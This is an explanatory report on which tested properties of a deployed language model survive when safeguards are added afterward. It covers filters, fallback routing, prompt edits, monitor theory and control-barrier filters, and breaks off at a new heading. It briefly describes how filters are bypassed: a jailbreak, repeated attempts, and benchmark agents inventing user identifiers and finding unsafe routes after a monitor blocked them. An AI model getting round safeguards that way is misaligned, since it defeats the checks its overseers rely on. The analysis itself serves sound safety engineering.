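# Which Verified Properties Survive When a Deployed AI Model Is Patched with Filters

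## What is patched, and what was verified

A large language model produces text by running its input through a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Developers test a model before they release it, and for some narrow questions they can prove mathematically how it will behave. But the public seldom uses the weights alone. The company that serves the model adds standing instructions before the user's message, runs programs that check inputs and outputs, and may send some requests to a different model. It keeps changing these parts after the tests, often because someone has obtained a dangerous answer or because a check blocks too much harmless work. Whether the earlier results still hold after such a change depends on the kind of result and the kind of change.

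In this report, the *bare model* is the trained weights run without added filters, fallback or other safeguards. The *deployed system* is the combination of weights, instructions, filters, routing and fallback that answers the user. A *patch* is any change that a company makes to a deployed system after evaluation to enforce or correct a behavior. A *verified property* is a statement about a system that rests on a proof, or on a measurement of a stated configuration.

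### One set of weights under two names

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released two models with the same weights. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, mainly defenders of important software, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), states, "The safeguards are what distinguish the two models". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests, Fable adds a set of classifiers to the shared weights. These are separate AI systems that sort text into categories. They look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers, and work on building frontier language models. When a classifier detects one of these, another model, at launch Claude Opus 4.8, may answer in Fable's place.

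Anthropic kept this arrangement after the first pair. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those two models. The current pair is also one model with two levels of safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). These pairs are unusually useful for studying patches because the weights cannot be the cause when Fable and Mythos behave differently under the same test.

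The name Mythos 5 covers at least three configurations, though. Anthropic tested the model without safeguards, but in its launch announcement it promised customers a version with safeguards lifted only "in some areas". Software defenders got it without the cybersecurity filters. Selected biology researchers were to get the same weights without the biology filters but with the cybersecurity filters.

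### The path of a request

When a user opens the Claude app, picks Fable 5 and asks how to exploit a flaw in network software, the app places a system prompt, a text of standing instructions, before the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company revises this text from time to time, and the revisions do not apply to the API, through which developers' own programs call the model. Developers using the API write their own system prompt or go without one.

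A *filter* is a rule or classifier that checks an input (the request) or an output (the answer) and decides whether it may pass. Anthropic runs Fable's classifiers on every request. If none fires, the weights produce the answer piece by piece. The weights can also produce a refusal, because training has made that the likely reply to some requests. Anthropic distinguishes such a refusal from a classifier's block, but a developer's program receives both under the same general label.

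Further checks can run while the model is writing its answer or after the answer is complete. *SoK*, a survey of these defenses (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), sorts filters by whether they act on the input, during the computation or on the output. A filter that acts during the computation can read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. Fable's defenses include such a detector, called a probe, which Anthropic has to train separately for each model. A block can therefore come before the first word or in the middle of a sentence. The system then either returns a refusal or uses a *fallback*, meaning it passes the request to another, usually weaker, model. The user in the example gets Opus 4.8's reply.

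### Patches that withhold and patches that change

A company can intervene at any point on this path.

| Patch | What it touches | What the user gets when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking filter | The text on its way in or out | A refusal in place of the answer |
| Hard-coded refusal | A fixed list of inputs or patterns | The same refusal every time |
| Fallback | The routing of flagged requests | An answer from other weights |
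| System-prompt edit | The input to the weights, in every conversation | A possibly different answer to any request |
| Steering vector (a direction added to the activations) | The computation inside the model | A possibly different answer wherever it is active |
| Small fine-tuning | Some of the weights, or a small set of added ones | A possibly different answer to any request |

Most of these have a counterpart in Anthropic's practice. In 2025, Anthropic gave developers a fixed test string that always triggers a refusal, so that they could check how their programs handle refusals. Shortly before Fable's launch, the company edited the system prompt so that the model would decline to give doses and drug combinations even when a user framed the question as harm reduction. According to the unofficial wiki jc-aiwiki, Fable's first safeguard against frontier model development was hidden and used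 steering vectors and small fine-tuning changes, among other methods. Anthropic replaced that safeguard with a visible fallback within days.

The first two rows of the table withhold answers and the other four change them. Wang and colleagues describe withholding as a function in which the filter assesses a text and returns *allow* or *block*. On *allow*, the model's response R goes out unaltered; on *block*, a safe reply R′, such as a one-line apology, replaces it. For a single request, the patched system can therefore produce only R′ or something the unpatched system could have produced. A block in mid-answer adds a third possible output, a truncated R, which Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* advises discarding. Outputs are not limited in this way after a prompt edit or the addition of a steering vector, since either can yield text that the unpatched system would never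 have written. Fallback also counts as changing the answer, because although a filter triggers it, the user receives a new answer from a different model with its own properties.

### The two errors of a filter

A filter can let a forbidden item through or stop a harmless one. The *miss rate* is the share of forbidden items that it lets through, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Invented counts for 10,000 requests show how the two relate:

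| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All requests | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is 5/100, or 5%, and the false positive rate is 198/9,900, or 2%. Despite these low rates, 198 of the 293 blocked requests, about two thirds, were harmless, because forbidden requests are rare. The model may still refuse some of the five forbidden requests that the filter missed. Wang and colleagues therefore count attacks that get past the filter separately from attacks that also draw harmful content from the model.

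Published figures often match neither error rate. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure corresponds to the bottom row of the table, 293 out of 10,000, except that it counts sessions instead of requests. Neither error rate can be calculated from it. Fable returned from a suspension in the summer of 2026 with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that in over 99% of cases the classifier blocked the jailbreak (a technique for getting around safeguards) that had led to the suspension. This gives a miss rate of under 1%, but only for that technique.

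A stricter filter misses less but blocks more harmless work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned Fable's classifiers on the strict side to launch sooner.

### Fallback in the apps and in the API

At launch, what happened to a flagged request depended on where the user had sent it. The web, desktop and phone apps automatically re-ran it on Opus 4.8. Users saw a notice and a label showing which model had answered, according to the Anthropic post that Constellation Research quoted. By default, the API returned a refusal and the category that had triggered it, and developers could write their own retry or opt in to an automatic one. In some other Claude interfaces, the switch to Opus was automatic and users could not turn it off.

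The API now lets a developer name up to three fallback models in order, or leave the choice to Anthropic, which recommends a model for some categories of refusal and none for others. Once a conversation has fallen back under the automatic option, later turns go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, so a harmless follow-up question may never reach Fable. If a classifier stops an answer partway through streaming, the fallback model continues from what Fable has already written. Testing either model alone does not cover the combined answer. Without streaming, the API drops the partial text and the fallback model starts again from the beginning.

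The fallback model can also change. Anthropic later sent Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Opus 5, a newer model than the one that handled them in June. Fable 5's own name and weights stayed the same throughout.

### What a result describes

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. If the serving software can emit only words from an approved list, no input can make it produce any other word, and nobody needs to sample answers to check. If the list is removed, the proof no longer applies. A measurement covers the cases someone tested and, with a margin of error, other cases drawn in the same way.

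Each of Anthropic's figures for harmful requests applies to the configuration in which it was measured. Fable 5 gave a harmless response to 96.94% of harmful single requests, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, when tested through the API without a system prompt. In the claude.ai configuration, which used a near-final version of the app's system prompt, it did so for 98.51%. The gap was larger in longer, simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, where Fable 5 responded appropriately throughout in 58% of conversations on the API and 96% on claude.ai.

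The margins of error, 14 points on the first figure and 6 on the second, are wide but do not come close to explaining the difference. Mythos 5, without Fable's classifiers, scored 54% on the API, statistically indistinguishable from Fable's 58%. This is expected, because the classifiers look for other subjects. Anthropic credits the system prompt with the improvement. The prompt also slightly increased refusals of harmless single requests on the same subject, from none on the API to 0.45% on claude.ai. A reader who knows only that "Fable 5 scored 96%" cannot tell whether the figure applies to a counseling product that a developer built on the API with a different prompt, or with none.

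The date of a result matters for the same reason. Anthropic calls its Fable 5 results in this area a "point-in-time snapshot" of early June 2026, because prompts and classifiers follow a different schedule from model releases. *Snapshot* usually means one fixed, identifiable version of a model, and Anthropic does hold the weights constant for each model name. But according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around those weights can change, which sometimes produces small differences in behavior.

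Testers also make configuration choices. Evaluation software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lets users run Fable 5 with or without a fallback model. This choice affects scores on a hacking exercise, because a flagged task ends in a refusal unless the fallback is enabled, in which case Opus 4.8 attempts it.

Some tests used a configuration that no customer will use. To test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, Anthropic used an earlier *helpful-only model*, a version trained without refusals, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The company did not compare that version directly with the final Mythos 5, but expects their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable, but applying the results to Mythos 5 depends on it. In a public contest, participants made about 100,000 attempts to break the safeguards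 on Opus 4.8, which had a set of filters similar to Fable's. Only a smaller private contest, with 2,000 submissions, targeted Fable itself.

### When a property carries over

Let S be the system before a patch and S′ the system after it. A property *carries over* if the fact that it held for S, together with the known facts about the patch, guarantees that it holds for S′. To show that a property does not carry over, it is enough to describe one system that has the property and one patch, consistent with the known facts, that removes it. A property that does not carry over may still hold for S′, but showing that it does requires new evidence.

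Suppose S never gives an answer longer than 1,000 words. If a blocking filter with a ten-word refusal is added, every output is either an answer S would have given before or the refusal, so the limit still holds, whatever the filter's miss rate. If a fallback model replaces the refusal, the limit carries over only if that model is known to respect it too. After an edit to the system prompt, whether the limit holds depends on why it held before. If the serving software cuts off every answer at 1,000 words and the edit doesn't change that software, the limit still holds. But if testers had merely never seen a longer answer, a new instruction to be thorough could lead S to exceed the limit.

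Measured rates can carry over in a weaker form. Suppose a model answers 90% of a fixed set of questions correctly, and a patch changes at most 2% of its answers to that set. All the changed answers may have been correct before, so the patched model is only guaranteed to score at least 88%. This guarantee requires that the 2% limit apply to the same questions. Fable's classifiers fire in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that figure doesn't limit how many answers they change on a test made up of hacking tasks, where they may fire on nearly every one.

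## The argument that a filter can only make a model safer

Repeating a model's tests takes time, and a company that adds a filter in a hurry would rather keep the results it already has. There is a simple argument for keeping them. A filter takes answers away and adds none, so a model that behaved acceptably without the filter must also behave acceptably with it. Written out, the argument has three premises:

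1. The patch only withholds outputs.
2. Whether the property holds depends on each transcript alone, and withholding outputs cannot violate it.
3. The model behind the filter behaves as it did in the tests.

If all three are true, the property carries over and nobody needs to test for it again. A *transcript* here is the record of one conversation, including any actions the model takes, such as sending an email.

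The argument is valid, so it can fail only if a premise is false. Premise 2 has the longest history, because computer scientists had to settle the same question for ordinary programs, namely which requirements a program can break just by stopping early.

### Safety and liveness properties

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, modeled one run of a program as a sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. They distinguished properties on which some "bad thing" never happens from properties on which some "good thing" eventually does. Applied to transcripts, their definitions are as follows:

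- P is a *safety property* if every transcript that violates P has a finite opening stretch that is beyond repair, meaning that P is violated however the transcript continues.
- P is a *liveness property* if every finite transcript, however bad it looks so far, has some continuation that satisfies P.

"The model never prints a customer's card number" is a safety property, because once the number is printed, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "The model eventually answers the question" is a liveness property, because an answer that hasn't come yet may still come. The word *safety* is technical here and has little to do with danger, so "never uses a semicolon" is a safety property, while "eventually gives a suicidal user a helpline number" is a liveness property.

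Stopping a transcript early cannot break a safety property. Let σ be a transcript that satisfies the safety property P, and let τ be σ cut off at some point. If τ violated P, it would begin with a stretch whose every continuation violates P. But σ begins with the same stretch, so it would violate P too, which contradicts the assumption. Blocking entire transcripts cannot break P either, because if every transcript in a collection satisfies P, so does every transcript that remains after some are removed.

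As with the 1,000-word limit on answers, the filter's miss rate does not affect whether the property holds. The property would hold even if the filter fired at random or served a different purpose. For example, if a model never prints card numbers, adding a filter that blocks answers about hacking cannot make it print them.

The proof covers filters that cut a transcript off, but not filters that delete something from the middle. For example, never stating a dose without first giving a warning is a safety property, and a model can satisfy it by writing the warning and then the dose. If a filter removes only the warning, the output violates the property even though the filter added nothing.

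### What a monitor can enforce

Preserving a property that a model already has is easier than imposing one that it lacks. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a violation, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties. Firewalls and the parts of an operating system that control access to files work this way. A monitor sees only one run, up to the present moment. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must stop it at once, even if the next step would have made it acceptable, because the program might end before taking that step.

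One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file yet and, once it has, halt the program at the first attempt to send. However, a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties, such as "no user waits longer than ten seconds", because halting the program does not stop time from passing.

Schneider also stated the principle behind premise 2: "ruling-out executions never invalidates a safety property". He warned that a policy strict enough to rule out every run also satisfies the principle. For example, a model that refuses every request complies with any list of things it must never do.

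Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, exclude this trivial solution by requiring a monitor to be both sound and transparent. *Soundness* means that everything the monitor outputs obeys the policy, and *transparency* means that the monitor preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy. A monitor that never outputs anything is sound but not transparent, and Ligatti and colleagues call such enforcement "conservative". A perfectly sound filter has a miss rate of zero, and a perfectly transparent one has a false positive rate of zero. The claim that a filter can only make a model safer concerns only soundness, so it can hold no matter how much usefulness is lost.

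An *edit automaton* is a monitor that can suppress individual actions and insert others, rather than only halt the program. It can therefore hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them once the series is complete and valid. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that this lets a monitor enforce some properties that are not safety properties, such as a rule that only finished transactions may take effect.

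The method fails when an action must reach the outside world before the next step can happen. A monitor cannot hold an email until it sees the reply, because the reply comes only after the email is sent. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applied the theory to AI agents, which are models that act through tools, and found the same limit. An edit automaton can enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because it can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must approve or block each action before it takes effect cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot recall a payment it has approved, and if it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that was about to confirm.

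Filters can achieve exact soundness for narrow rules about text. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, built a filter for streamed answers, which reach the user in small pieces. A filter that checks each piece only after sending it cannot take back the piece that completed a forbidden pattern. Frost's filter checks each piece before sending it, and Frost proved that it blocks at the same piece as a slower reference method that rescans the whole answer every time. The two methods agreed in all 101,653 test cases.

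In a demonstration, the filter enforces a rule that "color" and "shape" may not both appear as whole words. It lets "colors" and then "color" pass, but withholds the piece that contains "shape", even though the next letter might have been an *s* and "shapes" would have been allowed. A filter that has to decide before a word is finished will sometimes stop text that would have been harmless. Frost describes the result as conformance to a written policy and not as evidence of "semantic safety", since a paraphrase of the forbidden content would pass.

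### Refusal messages

When a filter replaces a blocked answer with a refusal, the refusal is a new output that the model may never have produced. Premise 1, read strictly, is therefore false of nearly every filter in use.

Adding a refusal message is often harmless, but the message can itself break a verified property. If testers have established that a model never names fentanyl, a filter whose refusal reads "I can't discuss fentanyl" breaks that property. A refusal in English can likewise break the property that the model always replies in the user's language. Schneider considered the equivalent case, in which a monitor notifies the program of a violation instead of halting it. He pointed out that this extends the run, which some policies allow and others do not.

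The repair is to check the refusal too. The safety property P carries over if, wherever the filter may cut in, the transcript up to that point followed by the refusal text R′ satisfies P. When the rule forbids certain words and the refusal is fixed, this usually means reading one sentence once. For the rule about the user's language, the company has to check the refusal against each language in which people write to the model.

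Ray proves that, for agents, a block never adds a violation, but Ray treats a block as an action with no effect on the outside world. The proof leaves out delays, retries and the agent's memory of the block. These omissions matter little for an assistant that drafts text, but more for an agent halfway through a bank transfer.

### Half an answer in JSON

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data. The text {"total": 12} is valid JSON, but removing its closing brace makes it invalid. A filter that stops an answer partway through can therefore break the guarantee that every answer is valid JSON, even if it adds no refusal.

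The proof about safety properties doesn't apply to the guarantee of valid JSON, because an unfinished JSON text can still become valid. The guarantee isn't only a liveness property either, since a text that starts with a closing brace can never become valid. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. Here, the safety property is that the text so far can still be completed into valid JSON, and the liveness property is that it is eventually completed. Cutting the answer short preserves the safety property but violates the liveness property.

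Two large providers document this failure. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a feature that limits the model's word choices so that its answer fits a format the developer specified. The page promises output that is "Always valid" but later lists exceptions: a refusal takes precedence over the format, and an answer that reaches its length limit may be incomplete. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* likewise warns that a refusal need not follow the format, and that in an older JSON mode a content filter can cut the answer off partway. In both cases the restriction on the model's words still works as designed, but it doesn't govern what the filter does afterward.

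A developer can easily overlook the failure. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops an answer, the API reports a successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. It also lists refused requests in a batch job as succeeded. A program that checks only for error codes will treat the partial answer as complete.

The company can fix this as an edit automaton would, by holding the answer back until it is complete and then releasing either the valid JSON or a prepared refusal that is also valid JSON in the required format. Users would then no longer see the answer as the model writes it.

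### The rate of harm delivered

So far the property has been absolute: the model never does something. For most harmful content no such result exists. The model produces some, and the filter catches most of it. Let p be the share of answers that would be harmful without the filter, and let m be the filter's miss rate on those harmful answers. The share of answers that reach users and are harmful is then

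d = p × m.

If the model produces harmful content in 0.4% of its answers and the filter misses 5% of those answers, harmful content reaches users in 0.4% × 5% = 0.02% of cases. In a million answers, the model writes 4,000 harmful ones and users receive 200 of them.

Since m cannot exceed 100%, d cannot exceed p. This is the statistical version of the proof above, and it supports the claim that a filter can only help, provided that p stays the same and harm is measured as a share of all requests. Suppose the model gives 10,000 answers, 40 of them harmful, and a bad filter blocks 2,000 answers, all harmless. Users still receive harmful answers to 0.4% of all requests, but those 40 are now 0.5% of the 8,000 answers delivered. An evaluator who samples only delivered answers would conclude that the filter had made the system worse.

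The benefit of adding more filters is hard to predict because it depends on how much their errors overlap. Schneider showed that a program running under several exact monitors obeys all their policies at once, but there is no equally simple rule for combining miss rates. Two filters that each miss 5% will together miss 0.25% if their errors are independent. If they miss the same items, they will together miss 5%, and the second filter will add only false positives. Filters trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots.

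A company also cannot keep lowering the miss rate without eventually raising the false positive rate. Ray shows that for any fixed information a filter can use, each miss rate has a lowest achievable false positive rate. No redesign or combination of filters using the same information can do better. A filter can improve on that limit only by using new information, such as the model's activations in addition to its text.

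### Why a miss rate may not hold for another model

The formula is exact when m is the filter's miss rate on the harmful answers of the model in question. In practice, m usually comes from a test set, and a filter misses some kinds of harmful text more often than others. In the following invented example, the filter misses 1% of blatant harmful answers and 41% of disguised ones.

| Harmful answers | Miss rate | Share of the test set | Share of this model's harmful answers |
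|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 1% | 90% | 20% |
| Disguised | 41% | 10% | 80% |
| Overall miss rate | | 5% | 33% |

On the test set, the filter misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5% of harmful answers. On this model's harmful answers, it misses 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 41% = 33%. The rate of harm delivered is therefore 0.4% × 33%, or about 0.13%, more than six times the earlier estimate, even though neither the filter nor the model has changed. Such a shift is plausible for a well-trained model, because training removes the answers that are easiest to recognize as harmful, which are also the ones a filter catches most easily.

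In published results, a filter's accuracy depends heavily on the test. *RealGuard* (2026) compared filters by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. When judging requests, Meta's Llama Guard 3-8B scored 98.94 on the test set HarmBench, 76.56 on WildGuard Test and 54.03 on ToxicChat. Roblox Guard 1.0 scored about 80 on both HarmBench and ToxicChat, so it did worse than Llama Guard on the first and better on the second. Some of these gaps may come from false alarms instead of misses, since F1 reflects both. Even so, these figures don't provide a single miss rate for Llama Guard that could be applied to a new product.

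The same filter's accuracy can also vary significantly with the model whose answers it checks. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found this by grouping one set of answers to adversarial prompts by the model that wrote them. The paper suggests that accuracy varied because developers trained some filters on the answers of a single model or family, Mistral in one case and Llama in another, and that filters with more varied training data generalized better.

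*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found a similar dependence in systems that attach retrieved documents to the user's question. The study collected answers from eight models to 6,795 harmful queries and counted how often a filter changed its verdict on the same answer when the documents were added to the filter's input. Answers from Google's gemma-7b-it produced the fewest changes for two versions of Llama Guard and the most for a filter built on GPT-oss-20B. Because the ranking of models differed between filters, a company would have to test each pairing of model and filter.

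Small differences in wording and context can change a filter's verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) examined how sensitive filters are to rephrasing that preserves an answer's meaning. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) paired each of 250 safe answers first with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. A filter that judges the answer should give the same verdict both times, but LLaDA-Guard called the answers unsafe 6 percentage points more often when the request was unsafe. The study also measured how much accuracy filters lose when harmless filler surrounds the decisive passage. A model that writes longer answers than its predecessor could therefore make an unchanged filter less accurate.

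According to Ray, a measured miss rate carries over from testing to use if the violations in the two settings are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that you can't tell from their statistics which setting they came from. Attackers deliberately break this condition by looking for whatever the filter misses. They can also try repeatedly. If a filter misses 5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting through at least once.

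### Where each premise fails

Premise 1, that the patch only withholds outputs, holds for a fixed refusal once someone has checked its text. It fails for fallback, an edited system prompt or a steering vector, because these change answers.

Premise 2 fails for two groups of properties. The first is liveness properties, which require something to happen. A filter can prevent it, for example by stopping an agent before it finishes its task. The second is properties that no single transcript can satisfy or violate, such as average accuracy, equal treatment of different groups and the secrecy of information. Schneider used secrecy to show that removing runs can create a violation. Suppose a patient's test result is either positive or negative, and a model without access to it guesses at random, which reveals nothing. If a filter with access to the record blocks every wrong guess, each answer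 that gets through reveals the result, even though the model could have given the same answer without the filter.

Premise 3, that the model behaves as before, is most likely to hold when a separate program checks one answer to one request. In a longer conversation, the refusal becomes part of what the model and its filters read next. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a classifier refusal, because otherwise the refusals will continue. Agents can respond to a block by trying something else. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes benchmark tests in which tool-using agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe routes after a monitor blocked the direct one. Ray concludes more generally that once blocking changes what an agent proposes next, runs recorded without the filter no longer determine how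 the agent and filter will perform together. In the formula, p is then no longer the rate that testers measured, and may be higher.

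## Guarantees that a task will be finished

A patch that only withholds outputs can still break a liveness property. A filter that blocks everything is sound in Ligatti and colleagues' sense, but an agent behind it never completes a booking, even if testers had proved before the patch that the agent completes every booking a customer asks for.

A realistic filter interferes as little as possible and acts only to prevent a violation. Control engineers have studied such filters for robots, vehicles and aircraft, where they can often prove both that a machine reaches its goal and that a filter keeps it safe. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (Reis and Aguiar, 2024) connects this work to the theory of safety and liveness. In control, safety means the machine never leaves a set of safe states. Liveness corresponds to *asymptotic stability*, which means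 the machine settles at its goal.

### A robot behind a round obstacle

Suppose a robot on a flat floor has its goal at (0, 0). At position (x₁, x₂), its controller commands the velocity (−x₁, −x₂), which points straight at the goal. Both coordinates shrink toward zero, so the robot approaches the goal from any starting point.

Now place a round obstacle with center (0, 3) and radius 1.5 on the floor. To keep the robot out, an engineer adds a filter based on a *control barrier function*. This is a function h that is positive outside the obstacle, zero on its edge and negative inside. Here, h can be half the squared distance from the center minus half the squared radius. The filter enforces the condition

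dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and at the edge it may not approach at all. If the controller's command meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest velocity that does.

A robot that starts at (0, 6) moves straight down and slows as it nears the top of the obstacle at (0, 4.5). There the controller commands a velocity of (0, −4.5), which points into the obstacle, and the nearest permitted velocity is (0, 0). The robot comes to rest there and never reaches its goal, even though the filter changed each command as little as safety allowed.

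With this controller, only robots that start exactly on the line above the obstacle get stuck. At the edge, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the obstacle and keeps the part that runs along the edge. At an angle θ from the top, the remaining velocity is 3 sin θ, directed away from the top, so a robot slightly to one side slides around the obstacle and reaches the goal. The resting point at the top is called a *saddle*, which attracts from some directions and repels in others.

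A different controller can trap the robot at the same point. Suppose the command is (−6x₁, −x₂), which pulls six times as strongly sideways as vertically. Without the obstacle, this controller also brings the robot to the goal from any starting point. With the obstacle, the velocity along the edge becomes (3 − 7.5 cos θ) sin θ, which is negative near the top, so the robot slides back toward that point.

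| Angle from the top | Velocity along the edge, equal pull | Velocity along the edge, stronger sideways pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.5, away from the top | 0.8, back to the top |
| 30° | 1.5, away from the top | 1.7, back to the top |
| 60° | 2.6, away from the top | 0.6, back to the top |
| 90° | 3.0, away from the top | 3.0, away from the top |

Every robot on the edge within about 66° of the top now ends up at (0, 4.5) and stays there. For this obstacle, the trap appears once the sideways pull is more than three times the downward pull.

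### The proof by Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada

The obstacle and the six-to-one pull come from *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020), which studies a popular design that handles safety and progress in one calculation instead of filtering a finished controller. The design measures progress with a *Lyapunov function* V, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and should keep falling as the robot moves. In the example, V = ½(6x₁² + x₂²). At each moment the design uses the smallest command that meets the barrier condition strictly and the progress condition as far as possible. In this example, the design has the same resting points as the filtered controller.

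Their first theorem identifies every point where such a system can rest. For a robot that can move freely in any direction, a point on the obstacle's edge can be one of these only if V rises fastest in the direction straight away from the obstacle, so that progress and avoidance require moving in exactly opposite directions.

Under the second theorem, such a point is a trap if the curvature of V there exceeds c times the curvature of h, where c is the slope of V divided by the slope of h. At (0, 4.5) the slopes are 4.5 and 1.5, so c = 3. In the sideways direction, V has curvature 6 and h has curvature 1, and 6 − 3 × 1 is positive, so the point is a trap. With equal pulls, V has curvature 1, so the result is 1 − 3 × 1 = −2 and the point is only a saddle. Reis and colleagues state the condition for all directions, but their proof needs it only along the edge, and the example meets it only there.

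Robots can get caught in the trap even if they start well away from the obstacle. In one simulation, a robot starting at (4, 4) failed to reach the goal.

Their remedy is to keep the two directions from lining up. The curves on which V is constant are ellipses, and the modified controller can rotate them around the goal. A second barrier function keeps the directions at least slightly apart whenever the robot is near the edge. They prove in their third theorem that the robot stays safe and that no resting point remains on the edge, assuming a convex obstacle, an input matrix of full rank (roughly, no redundant controls) and a V whose curves are not circles, since rotating a circle changes nothing. With this change, every simulated path of the simple robot reached the goal. The theorem doesn't guarantee that, because a robot with no resting point on the edge could still, for example, circle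 forever.

Other remedies have reduced safety. Reis and Aguiar describe an earlier method that frees a stuck robot by perturbing the safety constraint. If the robot is stuck at the obstacle's edge, the perturbation can let it enter.

### When the filtered system still arrives

No continuous controller can keep a robot out of a bounded obstacle and also bring it to the goal from every safe starting point. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on this older result. Intuitively, the robot passes the obstacle on the left from some starting points and on the right from others, and a continuous controller cannot switch abruptly between the two at the dividing line. At best, there is a single saddle point, where the robot gets stuck from only a negligible set of starting points. If the robot also cannot loop forever, it reaches the goal from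 almost every safe starting point.

For a robot in the plane with one bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues proved that the number of extra resting points is odd, leaving aside degenerate cases. Of k such points, (k + 1)/2 are saddles and (k − 1)/2 are traps. The controller with equal pulls has one saddle and no trap, while the one with the stronger sideways pull has two saddles and one trap.

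Testing the robot without the filter may not reveal whether adding the filter will create a trap. For a round obstacle and a robot that can move freely, Mestres and colleagues showed that two controllers can have identical convergence rates without the filter, yet only one acquires a trap when the filter is added. Changing α doesn't remove the trap. Choosing a different controller often does, but they constructed a non-convex obstacle for which every linear controller that works without the filter gets trapped with it.

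A full guarantee is possible in some cases when the limit is straight, such as a maximum sideslip angle for a vehicle. *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems* (Kiss, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which cases these are for linear systems with two state variables. While the filter holds the system at the limit, the system can move only along it. If that motion dies out by itself, the system returns to its goal from every starting point, whatever the value of α. If the motion grows, the system moves ever farther from its goal from some starting points, even though it never crosses the limit.

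With more variables, a system that is stable both with the filter on and with it off can still oscillate endlessly as it switches between the two. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for preventing this, which is that one quadratic Lyapunov function must decrease in both modes. It also shows how to search for a controller that meets the condition.

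The guarantee also survives if the filter never has to act. This happens when the safe region is the set of states where V is below some value, because V only falls under the original controller and the robot never moves toward the edge. *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives a controller that keeps the filter inactive in this way. The filter then only protects against faults that the mathematical model leaves out. In all these cases, engineers had to analyze the controller and the filter together, because the original proof that the robot arrives was not enough.

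### Shields for learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a *shield* between the learner and its environment. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces any unsafe action the learner chooses.

Engineers compute the shield in advance from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment may make the worst possible move at every turn. They find all the states from which the system can stay safe forever, and the shield permits only actions that keep the system in those states. For example, a car heading for a cliff would have to brake while it still has room to stop.

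The safety guarantee applies during and after training, regardless of how well the agent has learned, but only if the simplified model includes everything the real environment can do. The shield also guarantees minimum interference, meaning that it forbids an action only if the action could endanger safety.

A shield leaves it to the learner to earn reward and finish the task. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss what a shield must satisfy to preserve a learning algorithm's guarantee of converging to the best available behavior. But the best behavior that a shield permits may not include finishing the task. For example, the learner can never deliver a parcel if the only route to it crosses a forbidden zone.

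A shield added after training can also prevent an agent from finishing its task. Suppose a robot has learned to drive through a zone that the company later forbids, and the shield replaces "forward" with "wait". Waiting leaves the robot in the same position, so it chooses "forward" again, and the shield makes it wait again. If the shield had been there during training, waiting would have earned nothing and the robot could have learned a detour. A convergence result for agents trained with a shield therefore does not apply to an agent that gets its shield after training.

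### Language models that stop partway

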